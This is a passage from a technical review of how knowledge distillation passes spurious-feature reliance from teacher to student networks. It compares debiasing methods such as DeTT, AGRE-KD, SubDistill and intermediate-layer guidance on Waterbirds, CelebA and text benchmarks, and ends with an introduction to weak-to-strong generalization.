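| MultiNLI | 78.8% | 51.0% | 46.2% | 14.1% |

Distilled students did far better than students trained the standard way, even with hard labels in the loss. But on Waterbirds, students distilled with hard labels scored 22.9 points below their teacher, while those distilled without them scored 5.9 points below. On CelebA the gaps were 28.7 and 6.3 points. Removing the hard labels therefore cut the gap by about three quarters on both image datasets and by half on CivilComments, though CivilComments scores varied by several points between runs.

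On CelebA, the student trained partly on hard labels had higher average accuracy than its teacher (95.6% versus 92.9%), so average accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

One possible reason hard labels do harm, even though they are correct for the minority groups too, is that cross-entropy on a hard label always falls as the margin grows, and the background gives the student an easy way to increase the margin. The teacher's output is a finite target, so a student that overshoots it increases its loss. Matching the teacher may therefore limit margins much like the losses that Puli and colleagues proposed. Lee and Lee did not test this explanation.

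The teacher's probabilities also contain information that its top answers lack. Abbasi trained one student only on the top answers of a network-traffic classifier. This student's scores for how unfamiliar each input looked were no closer to the teacher's than an undistilled student's were. Students that learned from the full probabilities at a temperature of 4 did score inputs more like their own teachers.

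On MultiNLI, the distilled students did badly on every group, so their results need a different explanation. Average accuracy fell from 80.3% for the teacher to about 57% for both distilled students. At $a=1$, the average fell by 23.0 points and worst-group accuracy by 27.8, so most of the worst-group drop was a general loss of accuracy. That student was still fairly even across groups, with a gap of 6.3 points between average and worst-group accuracy, compared with 1.5 for the teacher and 36.6 for the student under standard training.

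The student's small size cannot fully explain this general failure, because the same network averaged 70.7% when Lee and Lee gave it the teacher's last layer and trained it to match the activations just before that layer. Standard training without a teacher averaged only 50.7%, when guessing would get about a third of the answers right, so the training set-up may have been poor for this dataset.

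### Which student to compare with

Cheng and colleagues reach the more pessimistic conclusion that distillation generally weakens a model's debiasing and adds little to the training of a robust student. Their study covers standard training and eight debiasing methods. Some of these debiasing methods first train a deliberately biased model and use its predictions to steer a second model towards other features. Others change the network's internal representation or retrain its last layer.

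The study tested the methods on four families of networks, each in five sizes: BERT and T5 for text, and ResNet and ViT (a vision transformer) for images. Each debiasing method was for either text or images, so the study cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data type. The text experiments used MultiNLI and a collection of question pairs, with separate test sets of deliberately misleading examples. The image experiments used the worst-performing groups in Waterbirds and CelebA.

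Cheng and colleagues made two comparisons for each method. First, they compared the teacher with its distilled student. Accuracy differed by 5.1 points on average on ordinary test data and 7.3 points on misleading data, with the teachers generally ahead. (They also report an average difference of 12.7 points in the spurious gap. This is hard to reconcile with the other two figures, since losing 5.1 and 7.3 points would widen the gap by only 2.2.)

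Second, Cheng and colleagues compared the distilled student with a network of the same size that used the same debiasing method without a teacher. On the text datasets, distillation changed accuracy on misleading data by no more than about a point. On the image datasets, the undistilled network did better on the worst group in 13 of 15 combinations of teacher and student size, by up to 7.5 points. Distilled students also made more confident predictions, and they suggest this is one reason the students were less robust.

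Larger teachers did not consistently help across the debiasing methods. A larger teacher also widened the smallest student's spurious gap in the earlier example, but those teachers had only standard training, so the example is weak evidence about robust teachers.

The two studies seem to disagree mainly because they use different baselines. Lee and Lee's distilled students look successful compared with students that had no debiasing. Cheng and colleagues compare theirs with students that are already debiased, which a teacher has much less room to improve.

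Lee and Lee's results support this explanation. Students they trained directly with group DRO had worst-group accuracies of 81.1% on Waterbirds, 86.4% on CelebA, 77.3% on CivilComments and 47.5% on MultiNLI. The distilled students at $a=1$ were 3 to 4 points better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and 2 to 3 points worse on CelebA and CivilComments.

Distillation did less well when the teacher was trained with Just Train Twice (JTT), a method that gives extra weight to the training examples that an earlier model misclassified. The distilled students scored far higher than students given standard training, but somewhat lower than students trained directly with JTT. On Waterbirds, the distilled student scored 73.6%, compared with 80.5% for direct JTT and 33.8% for standard training. On CelebA, the figures were 76.7%, 77.8% and 44.1% respectively.

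### All the baselines in one experiment

Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou (2024), in *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, include both kinds of baseline and students distilled from teachers that were not debiased. They debiased pretrained ResNet-50 teachers by retraining the last layer on data balanced across groups, then distilled ten teachers into a ResNet-18. The distilled students trained on the average of the teachers' outputs, without hard labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

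| Network and training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last layer retrained (the teachers) | 90.9% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-18, last layer retrained | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-18, distilled from retrained teachers | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| ResNet-18, standard training | 54.1% | 32.3% |
| ResNet-18, distilled from standard teachers | 46.4% | 28.8% |

Students distilled from retrained teachers did much better than models with standard training on both datasets, but 4 to 6 points worse than the ResNet-18 with its own last layer retrained. The gain must have come from debiasing the teachers, since distillation from standard teachers did not help. The retrained teachers differed from the standard ones only in their last layer, so the students became more robust purely because the teachers' outputs changed.

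The last row is also evidence that distillation can amplify reliance on a spurious feature. On Waterbirds, the standard teachers scored 65.6% on the worst group, and their student scored lower than both these teachers and a network of its own size trained without a teacher. The difference on CelebA is small enough to be noise. Abbasi did not find such amplification when planting a spurious feature in network-traffic data.

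Most of these losses disappeared when the students were also ResNet-50s. Students distilled from retrained teachers scored 90.2% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 90.9% and 88.2% for ResNet-50s with their own last layers retrained. Students distilled from standard teachers scored 63.7% on Waterbirds, close to the 65.6% from standard training. These results fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that robustness transfers best between networks of similar size, and they suggest that the smaller student's size is the most likely cause of the loss.

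The right baseline depends on the developer's data. Last-layer retraining of the student and group DRO both require examples with group annotations, while matching a teacher's outputs requires only the teacher and some unlabelled inputs. A developer with a robust teacher and no annotations can get most of the benefit through distillation, but a developer with annotations should at least try debiasing the student directly.

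### Inside the distilled networks

Cheng and colleagues also looked for a cause by comparing the students' layers with their teachers' using centred kernel alignment, a score that is high when two layers treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. On ordinary data, the students' early, middle and late layers resembled the corresponding teacher layers. On misleading data, the middle and late layers resembled the teacher's less closely.

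They present this as evidence that teacher and student differ in attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. But the score compares activations, which also depend on the rest of the network. The result shows roughly where the student begins to differ from its teacher, but not whether attention is responsible.

A second analysis estimated how much each component of a network raised or lowered the output logit. The attention heads had moderately positive effects in the teachers but negative effects in the distilled students, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to distillation. However, the heads also had negative effects in students trained without a teacher, so the cause may be the students' smaller size. A more convincing sign of distillation's effect is that the distilled students relied more on their fully connected layers, and less on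 attention, than the undistilled students did. Without an experiment that changes these components and measures robustness again, it is unclear whether this difference affects robustness.

### When the spurious feature is never wrong

Robust teachers helped much less in the wading-bird experiment by Chormai and colleagues. Students that learned only from the teacher's outputs did badly once every transfer image had a matching digit.

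Two differences probably explain the contrast with Waterbirds. First, the Waterbirds training set has 240 images with misleading backgrounds, and a student that follows the background cannot match a robust teacher on those images, whereas the digits were never misleading. Second, the Waterbirds students started from pretrained weights that already encoded birds well, while the wading-bird students started from random weights. No experiment has varied these two factors separately.

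Chormai and colleagues designed the experiment as a benchmark for subtask distillation, in which a small student learns only a few of a large teacher's classes. Besides matching outputs alone, they tested four methods that also match intermediate layers:

- Attention transfer matches maps of where in the image each layer responds most strongly.
- VID trains the student's activations to contain as much information as possible about the teacher's.
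- VKD matches activations through a map that can rotate them but not stretch them.
- SubDistill matches only the part of the teacher's activations that matters for the chosen classes.

Each method used four pairs of layers. The table compares SubDistill with the best of the other three layer-matching methods when none, half or all of the transfer images had digits.

| Teacher and student | Best other method: none | Half | All | SubDistill: none | Half | All |
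|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to a smaller ResNet18 | 92.3% | 91.6% | 61.6% | 93.6% | 91.7% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet101 to a mobile network | 91.3% | 75.1% | 30.7% | 96.8% | 92.7% | 66.9% |
| Vision transformer to a smaller model | 95.7% | 76.8% | 28.5% | 96.4% | 92.1% | 58.3% |

SubDistill stayed above 90% with digits on half the images, and it was the only method that scored well above chance in all three set-ups with digits on every image. But it lost 30 and 38 points in the two set-ups with larger teachers, so those students had partly relearned the digits. The other methods did little better than output matching in those two set-ups, which shows that matching some intermediate layers is not enough by itself.

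### How SubDistill works

The method comes from an earlier paper by Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*. Its first step is to find the relevant part of each teacher layer. For each input, it takes the teacher's two most probable classes and calculates the margin between them:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_{\text{first}}}{p_{\text{second}}}.$$

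It then measures how sensitive this margin is to each activation in the layer. It uses these sensitivities to select a set of perpendicular directions, $U$, along which the activations contribute most to the margin. Extra terms in the calculation also favour directions with large activations or large sensitivities. $U$ has as many directions as the student's layer has activations.

The second step trains the student to match the teacher along those directions, by minimising

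$$\mathbb E\left\| V(a_{\text{student}}-\mu_{\text{student}}) - U^\top(a_{\text{teacher}}-\mu_{\text{teacher}})\right\|^2.$$

Here $a$ is a layer's list of activations and $\mu$ is its average over the data. The learned matrix $V$ can only rotate or reflect the student's activations. The method scales the loss so that each layer counts about equally, then adds the usual loss for matching outputs.

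This loss makes it harder for a student to rely on the digit in two ways. First, the teacher's activations differ between two flamingos in different poses, even though both images have the same digit. A student that encodes only the digit cannot reproduce those differences. The same argument was made earlier for soft labels, but here the student has many more numbers to match for each image.

The second way depends on $V$. Suppose one of the student's activations encodes the bird and another encodes the digit. Many layer-matching methods use an unrestricted linear map between student and teacher, which could give the digit a weight of zero and perfectly match a teacher that ignores the digit. The student's later layers could still use the digit. A rotation cannot discard an activation, so any digit information missing from the selected teacher directions adds to the loss.

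Chormai and colleagues attribute SubDistill's stability to this tight alignment between student and teacher, and found some support for this in the ResNet18 students. With digits on every transfer image, SubDistill's student grouped images mainly by bird, while the other students tended to group them by digit. Chormai and colleagues also compared which parts of the image mattered most to the teacher and to three of the students, and found a positive correlation with the teacher only for SubDistill's student.

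But VKD also restricts its map in this way and did poorly when every image had digits on it, so the restriction cannot be the whole explanation. The original SubDistill paper removed one component at a time, using images without digits. The table shows the results for wading birds with the WideResNet101 teacher, and for a harder CIFAR-100 task, telling apart five kinds of people.

| Version of SubDistill | Wading birds | People |
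|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.8% | 60.9% |
| Student's average activation not subtracted | 93.3% | 47.7% |
| Layers not scaled to count equally | 94.7% | 59.2% |
| Random directions in place of relevant ones | 96.0% | 57.7% |
| Directions of greatest variation in place of relevant ones | 96.5% | 59.3% |

Subtracting the average activation mattered most, and choosing relevant directions made a fairly small difference. The eigenvalue theory of learning speed explains why. If a layer's activations have a large average, one eigenvalue of the matching loss is much larger than the rest, and gradient descent is slow along all the other directions. Subtracting the average brings the eigenvalues closer together, so the student can match more of the teacher's activations in the same training time.

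Part of SubDistill's robustness could therefore come from easier optimisation rather than its choice of directions. This is uncertain because the researchers ran the test only without digits, when there was no spurious feature to exclude. Choosing relevant directions may matter more on biased data.

### Evidence from other layer-matching experiments

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* provides independent evidence that intermediate layers can help. The researchers trained a teacher on a clean fifth of a set of chest X-rays and a student on the rest, to which they had added a shortcut that always matched the diagnosis. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they compared how often the student detected the disease when the shortcut matched the diagnosis and when it did not.

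When the shortcut was a small square in a fixed position, the difference in detection rate was 100 percentage points under standard training, 66 with output matching, and 8 when the student also received guidance at five intermediate layers. For a shortcut made of faint noise across the image, the differences were 100, 83 and 38 points. To provide this guidance, the researchers attached small classifiers to intermediate layers of both networks and trained the student to match the teacher's predictions at each one, rather than matching activations directly. The student's loss also included hard labels that always agreed with the shortcut, so guidance at intermediate layers can offset much of their effect.

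Training a student to match its teacher's internal activations doesn't always work better than training it to match the teacher's outputs. In Abbasi's experiments, one student learned to match the teacher's outputs, and another learned to match how similar inputs were to each other in the teacher's last hidden layer. The second student gained less of the teacher's ability to detect unfamiliar traffic, although Abbasi had not tuned the weight of the similarity loss.

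Lee and Lee had mixed results when they copied the teacher's last layer into the student and matched only the activations before it. Compared with output matching at $a=1$, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.4% to 89.0% on CelebA but fell from 84.9% to 71.4% on Waterbirds. Minority images make up only 5% of the Waterbirds training data, so a student can match its teacher closely on average but badly on those images. Lee and Lee's own method, which gives more weight to images that a biased model gets wrong, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 87.5%.

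## Methods that keep the spurious feature out of the student

Lee and Lee's DeTT (Debiasing by Teacher Transplanting) changes both what the student copies from its teacher and how much each training example counts. Other methods identify the important examples differently, choose among several teachers, guide the student's intermediate layers, or push the student away from an earlier version of its teacher. Jacobian matching, contrastive matching and SubDistill, described earlier, change only what the student must match. Most of these methods can only pass on robustness that the teacher already has.

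### Copying the last layer and reweighting examples

DeTT has three steps:

1. Train a model in the standard way, stop it early, and list the training examples it gets wrong. Most of the exceptions to the spurious feature should be on this list. A fully trained model would be useless here, because it gets nearly all its training examples right.
2. Copy the teacher's last layer into the student and freeze it. If the student has fewer activations than this layer expects, add a few trainable layers in between.
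3. Train the rest of the student to match the teacher's activations just before the last layer, giving extra weight to the listed examples. Lee and Lee used a weight of 50.

The copying step builds on last-layer retraining, described earlier. DeTT uses the class labels only to make the list. It needs group labels only for a small validation set, which the developer uses to choose the weight.

Lee and Lee tested the two changes separately. In the table, "copying" means both using the teacher's frozen last layer in the student and matching activations instead of outputs, because they always did these together. The figures are worst-group accuracies, and no student's loss included hard labels.

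| Student | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 84.9% | 84.4% |
| Copying only | 71.4% | 89.0% |
| Upweighting only | 86.3% | 89.1% |
| Both (DeTT) | 87.5% | 89.5% |

Once the exceptions have extra weight, copying the last layer adds 1.2 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA, both within the variation between runs. Without the extra weight, copying does serious damage on Waterbirds. So there is little reason to copy the last layer for image tasks, especially as the added layers make the student larger.

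The evidence for copying is stronger on MultiNLI, where copying raised worst-group accuracy from 51.0% to 64.1% and DeTT raised it to 70.2%. But DeTT also raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 74.8%, so much of the gain came from the student being better at the task overall. Lee and Lee did not test upweighting alone on text.

With copying, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 76.6% at a weight of 5 to 84.7% at 20 and 87.5% at 50, the largest value tested. On CelebA, weights of 5 and 20 did slightly worse than no upweighting. A developer without group labels would have no good way to choose the weight.

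How well DeTT works also depends on how the teacher was made robust. A teacher trained with Just Train Twice scored 86.0% on the worst Waterbirds group, but its DeTT student scored only 77.0%. The student classified every group in the training set perfectly, although its loss contained no true labels. Lee and Lee conclude that the teacher's activations were overfitted to the training images. If so, the student had learned to reproduce memorised answers, and matching them more closely would not help it on new images.

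The matching step needs no labels, so it can also run on other images. Lee and Lee trained students to match the same teachers on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, without upweighting. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.1%, about 11 points higher than with copying on the biased images. On CelebA it was 80.6%, about 8 points lower than with copying on the original photographs, perhaps because ImageNet contains few portraits.

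The Waterbirds result fits the argument that students relearn a feature when it predicts the teacher's outputs on the transfer data. Birds and backgrounds vary much more freely in ImageNet than in the Waterbirds training set. But ImageNet is also vastly larger, and the experiment does not separate the effect of size from the effect of this variation. The method is appealing in practice because the developer needs only the robust teacher and photographs during distillation, with no labels or annotations.

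### Finding the exceptions from early layers

DeTT makes its list once, using a separate model. Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, get the example weights from the student and update them throughout training. They reason that early layers mostly hold simple features, so a classifier that uses only an early layer's output should fail on the examples where the simple feature is misleading.

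They checked this by training a ResNet-18 for one pass through the data and fitting a linear classifier to each layer. On Waterbirds, the classifiers on early layers got almost all the minority images wrong, while the one on the final layer already got many of them right. Only about 10% to 20% of the images the early classifiers got wrong belonged to minority groups, but the classifiers were more confident in their mistakes on these images, so confidence can help to pick them out.

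The method repeats the following steps after every pass through the data:

1. Train a small extra classifier on an early layer of the student, using the class labels.
2. Give a weight of 1 to each example that this classifier gets right. For each mistake, measure the margin $m$, which here is the difference between its two highest probabilities, and set the weight to $e^{\beta m^{\alpha}}$.
3. Train the student for another pass to match the teacher's outputs, using these weights and no hard labels.

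The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how sharply the weight depends on confidence and how large it can get. For Waterbirds, Tiwari and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=4$. A mistake with a margin of 1 then has a weight of 55, one with a margin of 0.5 has a weight of 48, and one with a margin of 0.01 has a weight of 24. With these settings, confidence has little effect on the weight, and the method behaves much like DeTT, which uses a fixed weight of 50. Worst-group accuracy stayed between 88.9% and 90.8% when they varied both constants, including settings where confidence mattered much more.

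Minority-group images received higher weights on average, as intended. Going by group size, the average weight was 49 for waterbirds on land and 39 for landbirds on water, the two minority groups, compared with 11 for waterbirds on water and 3 for landbirds on land. This raised the minority groups' share of the total weight from 5% to about 31%.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
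|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation (Lee and Lee) | 84.9% | 84.4% | 74.0% | 51.0% |
| DeTT (Lee and Lee) | 87.5% | 89.5% | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| Early readouts | 89.8% | 89.6% | 78.3% | 78.9% |
| Teacher used for early readouts | 91.4% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, the student's worst group was one where bird and background agreed, so the background was no longer its main source of error. On the two text datasets, the student did slightly better than its teacher.

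Early readouts scored higher than DeTT on all four datasets, though by only 0.1 points on CelebA. But the comparison is not a clean one. The scores that Tiwari and colleagues give for plain distillation are identical to Lee and Lee's, down to the standard deviations, so they probably did not rerun it. On MultiNLI, average accuracy was 80.1%, against 57.3% for plain distillation. Better training settings could explain much of that difference, and without plain distillation in the same set-up it is hard to say how much the weights contributed. (Their table also gives DeTT 77.9% on the worst MultiNLI group, where Lee and Lee reported 70.2%.)

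Moving the extra classifier to different layers tested the idea behind the method more directly. On Waterbirds, the student did better with the classifier on an early layer than on the last one, which supports the idea.

### Choosing among several teachers

Kenfack and colleagues change whose outputs the student follows. On the two image datasets, averaging ten debiased teachers gave a student that was 4 to 6 points worse than one with its own last layer retrained. Their alternative, adaptive group-robust ensemble distillation, or AGRE-KD, gives each teacher a different weight on each image. It uses a biased model, which can be any network with standard training, as an example of what to avoid:

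1. For each image, compute the gradient that would make the student match the biased model.
2. Compute the gradient that would make the student match each teacher.
3. Give each teacher a weight of 1 minus the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the biased model's. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they are opposite.
4. Train the student on the weighted average of the losses.

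If the cosines for three teachers are 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2, their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 1.2, so the teacher that differs most from the biased model gets two thirds of the total weight for that image. Training the student requires no class or group labels, but debiasing the teachers required a group-balanced dataset.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for ResNet-18 students on the two image datasets and for DistilBERT students on CivilComments. AE-KD is an earlier ensemble method that looks for a direction that satisfies as many teachers as possible.

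| Student | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten debiased teachers | 82.9% | 83.4% | 75.0% |
| AE-KD, same teachers | 85.0% | 87.5% | 74.8% |
| AGRE-KD, same teachers | 87.9% | 91.9% | 75.9% |
| No teacher, last layer retrained | 86.7% | 88.9% | 76.5% |

On the image datasets, AGRE-KD recovered the performance lost by averaging the teachers. Its student did about as well as one debiased directly, with a lead that was small compared with the variation between runs. AGRE-KD's weights only divide influence among the teachers, so the gain over averaging must come from differences between teachers on the same image, even though all ten had the same architecture and debiasing.

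Using only the direction of the gradients, rather than both their direction and size, raised worst-group accuracy from 81.5% to 86.8% on Waterbirds and from 87.9% to 90.9% on CelebA.

AGRE-KD is most useful when a developer has several teachers and doesn't know which are robust. With one debiased teacher among five, it still did far better than the other ensemble methods, which followed the biased majority. When all the teachers were biased, it scored 55.0% on Waterbirds and 37.6% on CelebA. This was better than averaging the same teachers, but only slightly better than the 54.1% and 32.3% from a student trained without a teacher. AGRE-KD also needs a lot of computation, because it calculates a separate gradient for every teacher on every image.

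### Learning from a small clean dataset

The three methods above assume that someone has already debiased a large teacher. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* instead starts from a small dataset with the shortcut removed, which may be easier to get. The teacher can be the same size as the student or smaller.

1. Train the teacher on the clean data, then freeze it.
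2. Attach small classifiers to its intermediate layers and train them on the same task.
3. Train the student on the large biased dataset with hard labels. Add a penalty at several layers, and at the output, for differences between the student's predictions and the teacher's.
4. After each pass, freeze the student and retrain the small classifiers on its own intermediate layers.

The method needs no labels for the shortcut in the large dataset, but someone must know enough about possible shortcuts to choose clean examples. Guidance at five layers worked about as well as guidance at 17.

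The choice of layers matters because different shortcuts affect a network at different depths. In networks trained the standard way, faint noise across the image made predictions overconfident from the earliest layers, whereas a small square did so mainly in the later ones. This suggests that guidance might also work by stopping the student from becoming confident too early, regardless of what the teacher knows about the disease.

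The researchers tested this by replacing or removing the teacher. One alternative used a network trained only on ImageNet as the teacher. Another used no teacher and pushed the student's intermediate predictions towards equal probabilities for both classes. The table shows results for a square in a fixed position that always matched the diagnosis in training. The "gap" is the difference in detection rate used earlier to measure reliance on the shortcut. AUC is measured on test images in which the square no longer predicts the diagnosis.

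| Guidance for the student | Chest X-rays: gap | Chest X-rays: AUC | Skin images: gap | Skin images: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 100 points | 0.53 | 78 points | 0.60 |
| Teacher trained on clean medical images | 8 points | 0.75 | 4 points | 0.78 |
| Teacher trained on ImageNet only | 24 points | 0.66 | 32 points | 0.68 |
| No teacher, low confidence encouraged | 11 points | 0.68 | 7 points | 0.73 |

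Encouraging low confidence removed most of the gap without any clean data. The clean teacher mainly helped by making the student's diagnoses more accurate. For noise across chest X-rays, both alternatives had slightly smaller gaps than the clean teacher but lower AUCs.

A clean dataset of 5% of the skin images, or 56 pictures, was enough to reduce the gap substantially, and larger datasets worked better. A teacher trained at a different hospital also helped but needed more images. The method reduced but did not eliminate the bias in the most realistic test, which used synthetic brain scans in which a subtle change of shape went with the disease 65% of the time.

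The comparisons with other debiasing methods are less convincing. When the square matched the diagnosis in 95% of chest X-rays, the gap was 9 points with the clean teacher, 95 with Just Train Twice and 98 with group DRO. But the researchers used recommended settings for the other methods without tuning them for this data. A developer who has the clean images could also deploy the teacher, and the paper's tables don't include the teacher's own score. Most of the experiments also used validation data without the correlation to decide when to stop training, and many hospitals could not obtain such data.

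### Pushing the student away from an earlier teacher

Raza, Tariq and Son (2026), in *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer*, propose a method that is meant to work without a robust teacher, group labels or clean data. They assume that a network relies on shortcuts early in training and stops relying on them later. If so, comparing an early copy of the teacher with the final one should reveal which directions in the teacher's activations are shortcuts.

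They save the teacher 15% of the way through training. For each image, let $s$, $f$ and $e$ be the activations of the student, the final teacher and the early teacher, each scaled to length one. The contrastive loss is

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log\frac{e^{s\cdot f/\tau}}{e^{s\cdot f/\tau}+e^{s\cdot e/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s\cdot f_j/\tau}},$$

where $f_j$ are the final teacher's activations for other images and $\tau$ is 0.07. It falls as the student's activations become more like the final teacher's on the same image, and less like the early teacher's.

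For the suppression loss, they take the difference between the early and final teacher's activations on each image in a batch. They find the four directions along which these differences are largest, $U$, and penalise the student for using them:

$$L_{\text{suppress}} = \max\!\left(0,\ \|U^\top s\| - 0.1\right).$$

The student trains on both losses together with ordinary distillation and cross-entropy on the hard labels.

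The method had the highest accuracy on 11 of 13 teacher-student pairs across three ordinary image datasets, and it beat plain distillation on 12, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. It also reduced errors on corrupted images for five of six pairs, but by less than one point. When a ResNet-34 was distilled into a ResNet-18, plain distillation reached 80.2% accuracy. Adding either of the method's two losses alone did not improve this (80.2% and 80.15%), but adding both raised it to 80.5%.

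These results are reasonable evidence that the method distils image classifiers slightly better, but poor evidence that it suppresses shortcuts, because the experiments have no known spurious feature and so no worst-group accuracy. Raza and colleagues show that the student's activations point away from the difference between the two teachers, but the losses train the student to do exactly that. The choice of early checkpoint also made little consistent difference to accuracy, which was 80.25% with a checkpoint from 5% of the way through training, 80.5% at 15%, 80.2% at 20% and 80.6% at 30%.

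Whether teachers rely less on shortcuts as they train depends on the data. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 improved from 6.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group after one pass to 60.0% after 300, which supports the assumption. But a teacher can still rely heavily on the shortcut when training ends. Kenfack and colleagues' fully trained standard teachers scored 65.6% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 37.5% in CelebA, and a student trained to imitate such a teacher would learn its remaining bias. Tsoy and Konstantinov saw a network lose some of what it had learned about the harder feature late in training, on images where the easier feature always predicted the correct label. In that case, the early checkpoint might be the better one to imitate.

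Even when the assumption holds, the suppression loss can also penalise the student for using the core feature, because it finds directions that changed a lot, whether they shrank or grew. In the earlier two-feature model, the spurious part of the teacher's output peaks at 0.54 at time 1.1, when the core part is 0.40. By time 20, the spurious part has fallen by 0.49 to 0.05, and the core part has grown by 0.55 to 0.95. If the activations hold the two parts as separate coordinates, the direction of greatest change contains slightly more of the core feature than of the spurious one, so the loss penalises the student for using both.

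Raza and colleagues state a theorem that the method finds the shortcut directions if these change more than the others. The two-feature model violates this condition. The proof also has a gap. They assume that shortcut and robust features lie in perpendicular directions, and conclude that the features' changes do not mix in the calculation. That would follow only if the changes were also uncorrelated across images, and in a biased dataset the two features are correlated almost by definition.

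In the CIFAR-100 teacher, the four directions shrank overall, from 0.25 of the activation at the early checkpoint to 0.13 at the end, so the method may well have found something that teacher was discarding. Nobody has shown that it was a spurious feature, and the obvious next step would be a test on Waterbirds or CelebA.

### Better data, smaller steps and the teacher's weights

Cheng and colleagues propose three simpler remedies for the loss of robustness they observed:

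- **Better data.** For images, they train on data with equal numbers from each group. For text, they use generated examples, filtered to remove spurious correlations.
- **Stepwise distillation.** They distil the teacher into a slightly smaller network, distil that into a smaller one again, and continue until they reach the size they want.
- **Starting from the teacher's weights.** If the student is smaller, it starts with the teacher's first few layers.

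The table shows the average difference in accuracy between teacher and student, in points.

| Distillation | Ordinary test data | Misleading test data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Stepwise | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Starting from the teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 |

Better data helped most, as one would expect if students relearn spurious features from the transfer data. But balancing the groups requires group labels, and a developer who has them could debias the student directly. Stepwise distillation needs no extra labels and fits the finding that robustness transfers best between networks of similar size. However, the developer has to train every network in the chain.

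These averages show only that the teacher and student became more alike. In the text experiments, Cheng and colleagues changed the training data for both models, so a smaller difference could partly reflect a change in the teacher. To choose between the remedies, a developer would need the students' own accuracy on misleading data.

### What each method requires

For a developer who has a robust teacher and a small validation set with group labels, the sensible first choice is plain distillation with extra weight on the exceptions to the spurious correlation. It is simple, does not change the student's architecture, and on images achieves most of what the more complicated methods do. Without group labels, changing the transfer data is more promising than changing the loss. In the table, "group labels" refers only to labels used during distillation. Most of the robust teachers also needed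 group labels for their own training.

| Method | Group labels | Robust or clean teacher | Other data or models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation with upweighting | Small validation set | Yes | An early-stopped biased model | Good on two image datasets |
| DeTT | Small validation set | Yes | An early-stopped biased model | Four datasets; copying adds little on images |
| DeTT's matching step on ImageNet | None | Yes | Unlabelled photographs | Promising on Waterbirds, weaker on CelebA |
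| Early readouts | Validation set | Yes | None | Higher scores than DeTT on four datasets, but borrowed baselines |
| AGRE-KD | None | At least one | Several teachers and a biased model | Good on two image datasets, little gain on text |
| Guidance at intermediate layers | None | Yes, trained on clean data | A small clean dataset | Large effects on planted shortcuts |
| Anti-Shortcut Distillation | None | No | An early copy of the teacher | Small accuracy gains; no worst-group results |
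| Better data | Yes, for images | Yes | Balanced or filtered data | Teacher and student closer on average |
| Stepwise distillation | None | Yes | Networks of intermediate sizes | Teacher and student closer on average |
| Starting from the teacher's weights | None | Yes | None | Small effect |

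## When the student is stronger than a biased teacher

In weak-to-strong training, a capable pretrained model learns from the labels of a weaker one and often becomes more accurate than its teacher. If the teacher relies on a spurious feature, a strong student might correct the resulting mistakes or copy them.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this set-up as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels. They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

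$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. In one ImageNet experiment the teacher scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%, so the student recovered 42% of the gap. With language models from the GPT-4 family, large students often recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks, but students recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

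The student may learn to imitate the teacher's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as the student began to fit the teacher's errors. An extra loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers reduced this imitation. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

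How much a student improves on its teacher depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes, as well as the number. In a test on science questions, Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. The student hardly improved on the teacher when it could reproduce the mistakes exactly from its own features, but it was much more accurate than its labels when the mistakes were random. A teacher that relies on the background makes mistakes that a strong student can reproduce, because the student can detect the background too.

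Anthropic's more recent *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes AI agents that recovered 0.97 of the gap on a chat dataset, compared with 0.23 for the best result of two human researchers. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared in production.

### A model of a biased teacher

In *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2026) analyse a regression problem with two features. The core feature is a long list of numbers that determines the label, apart from random noise. The group feature is a short list that indicates whether an example is typical. If the task is to tell cows from camels, the core feature describes the animal, and the group feature describes whether it is in its usual surroundings.

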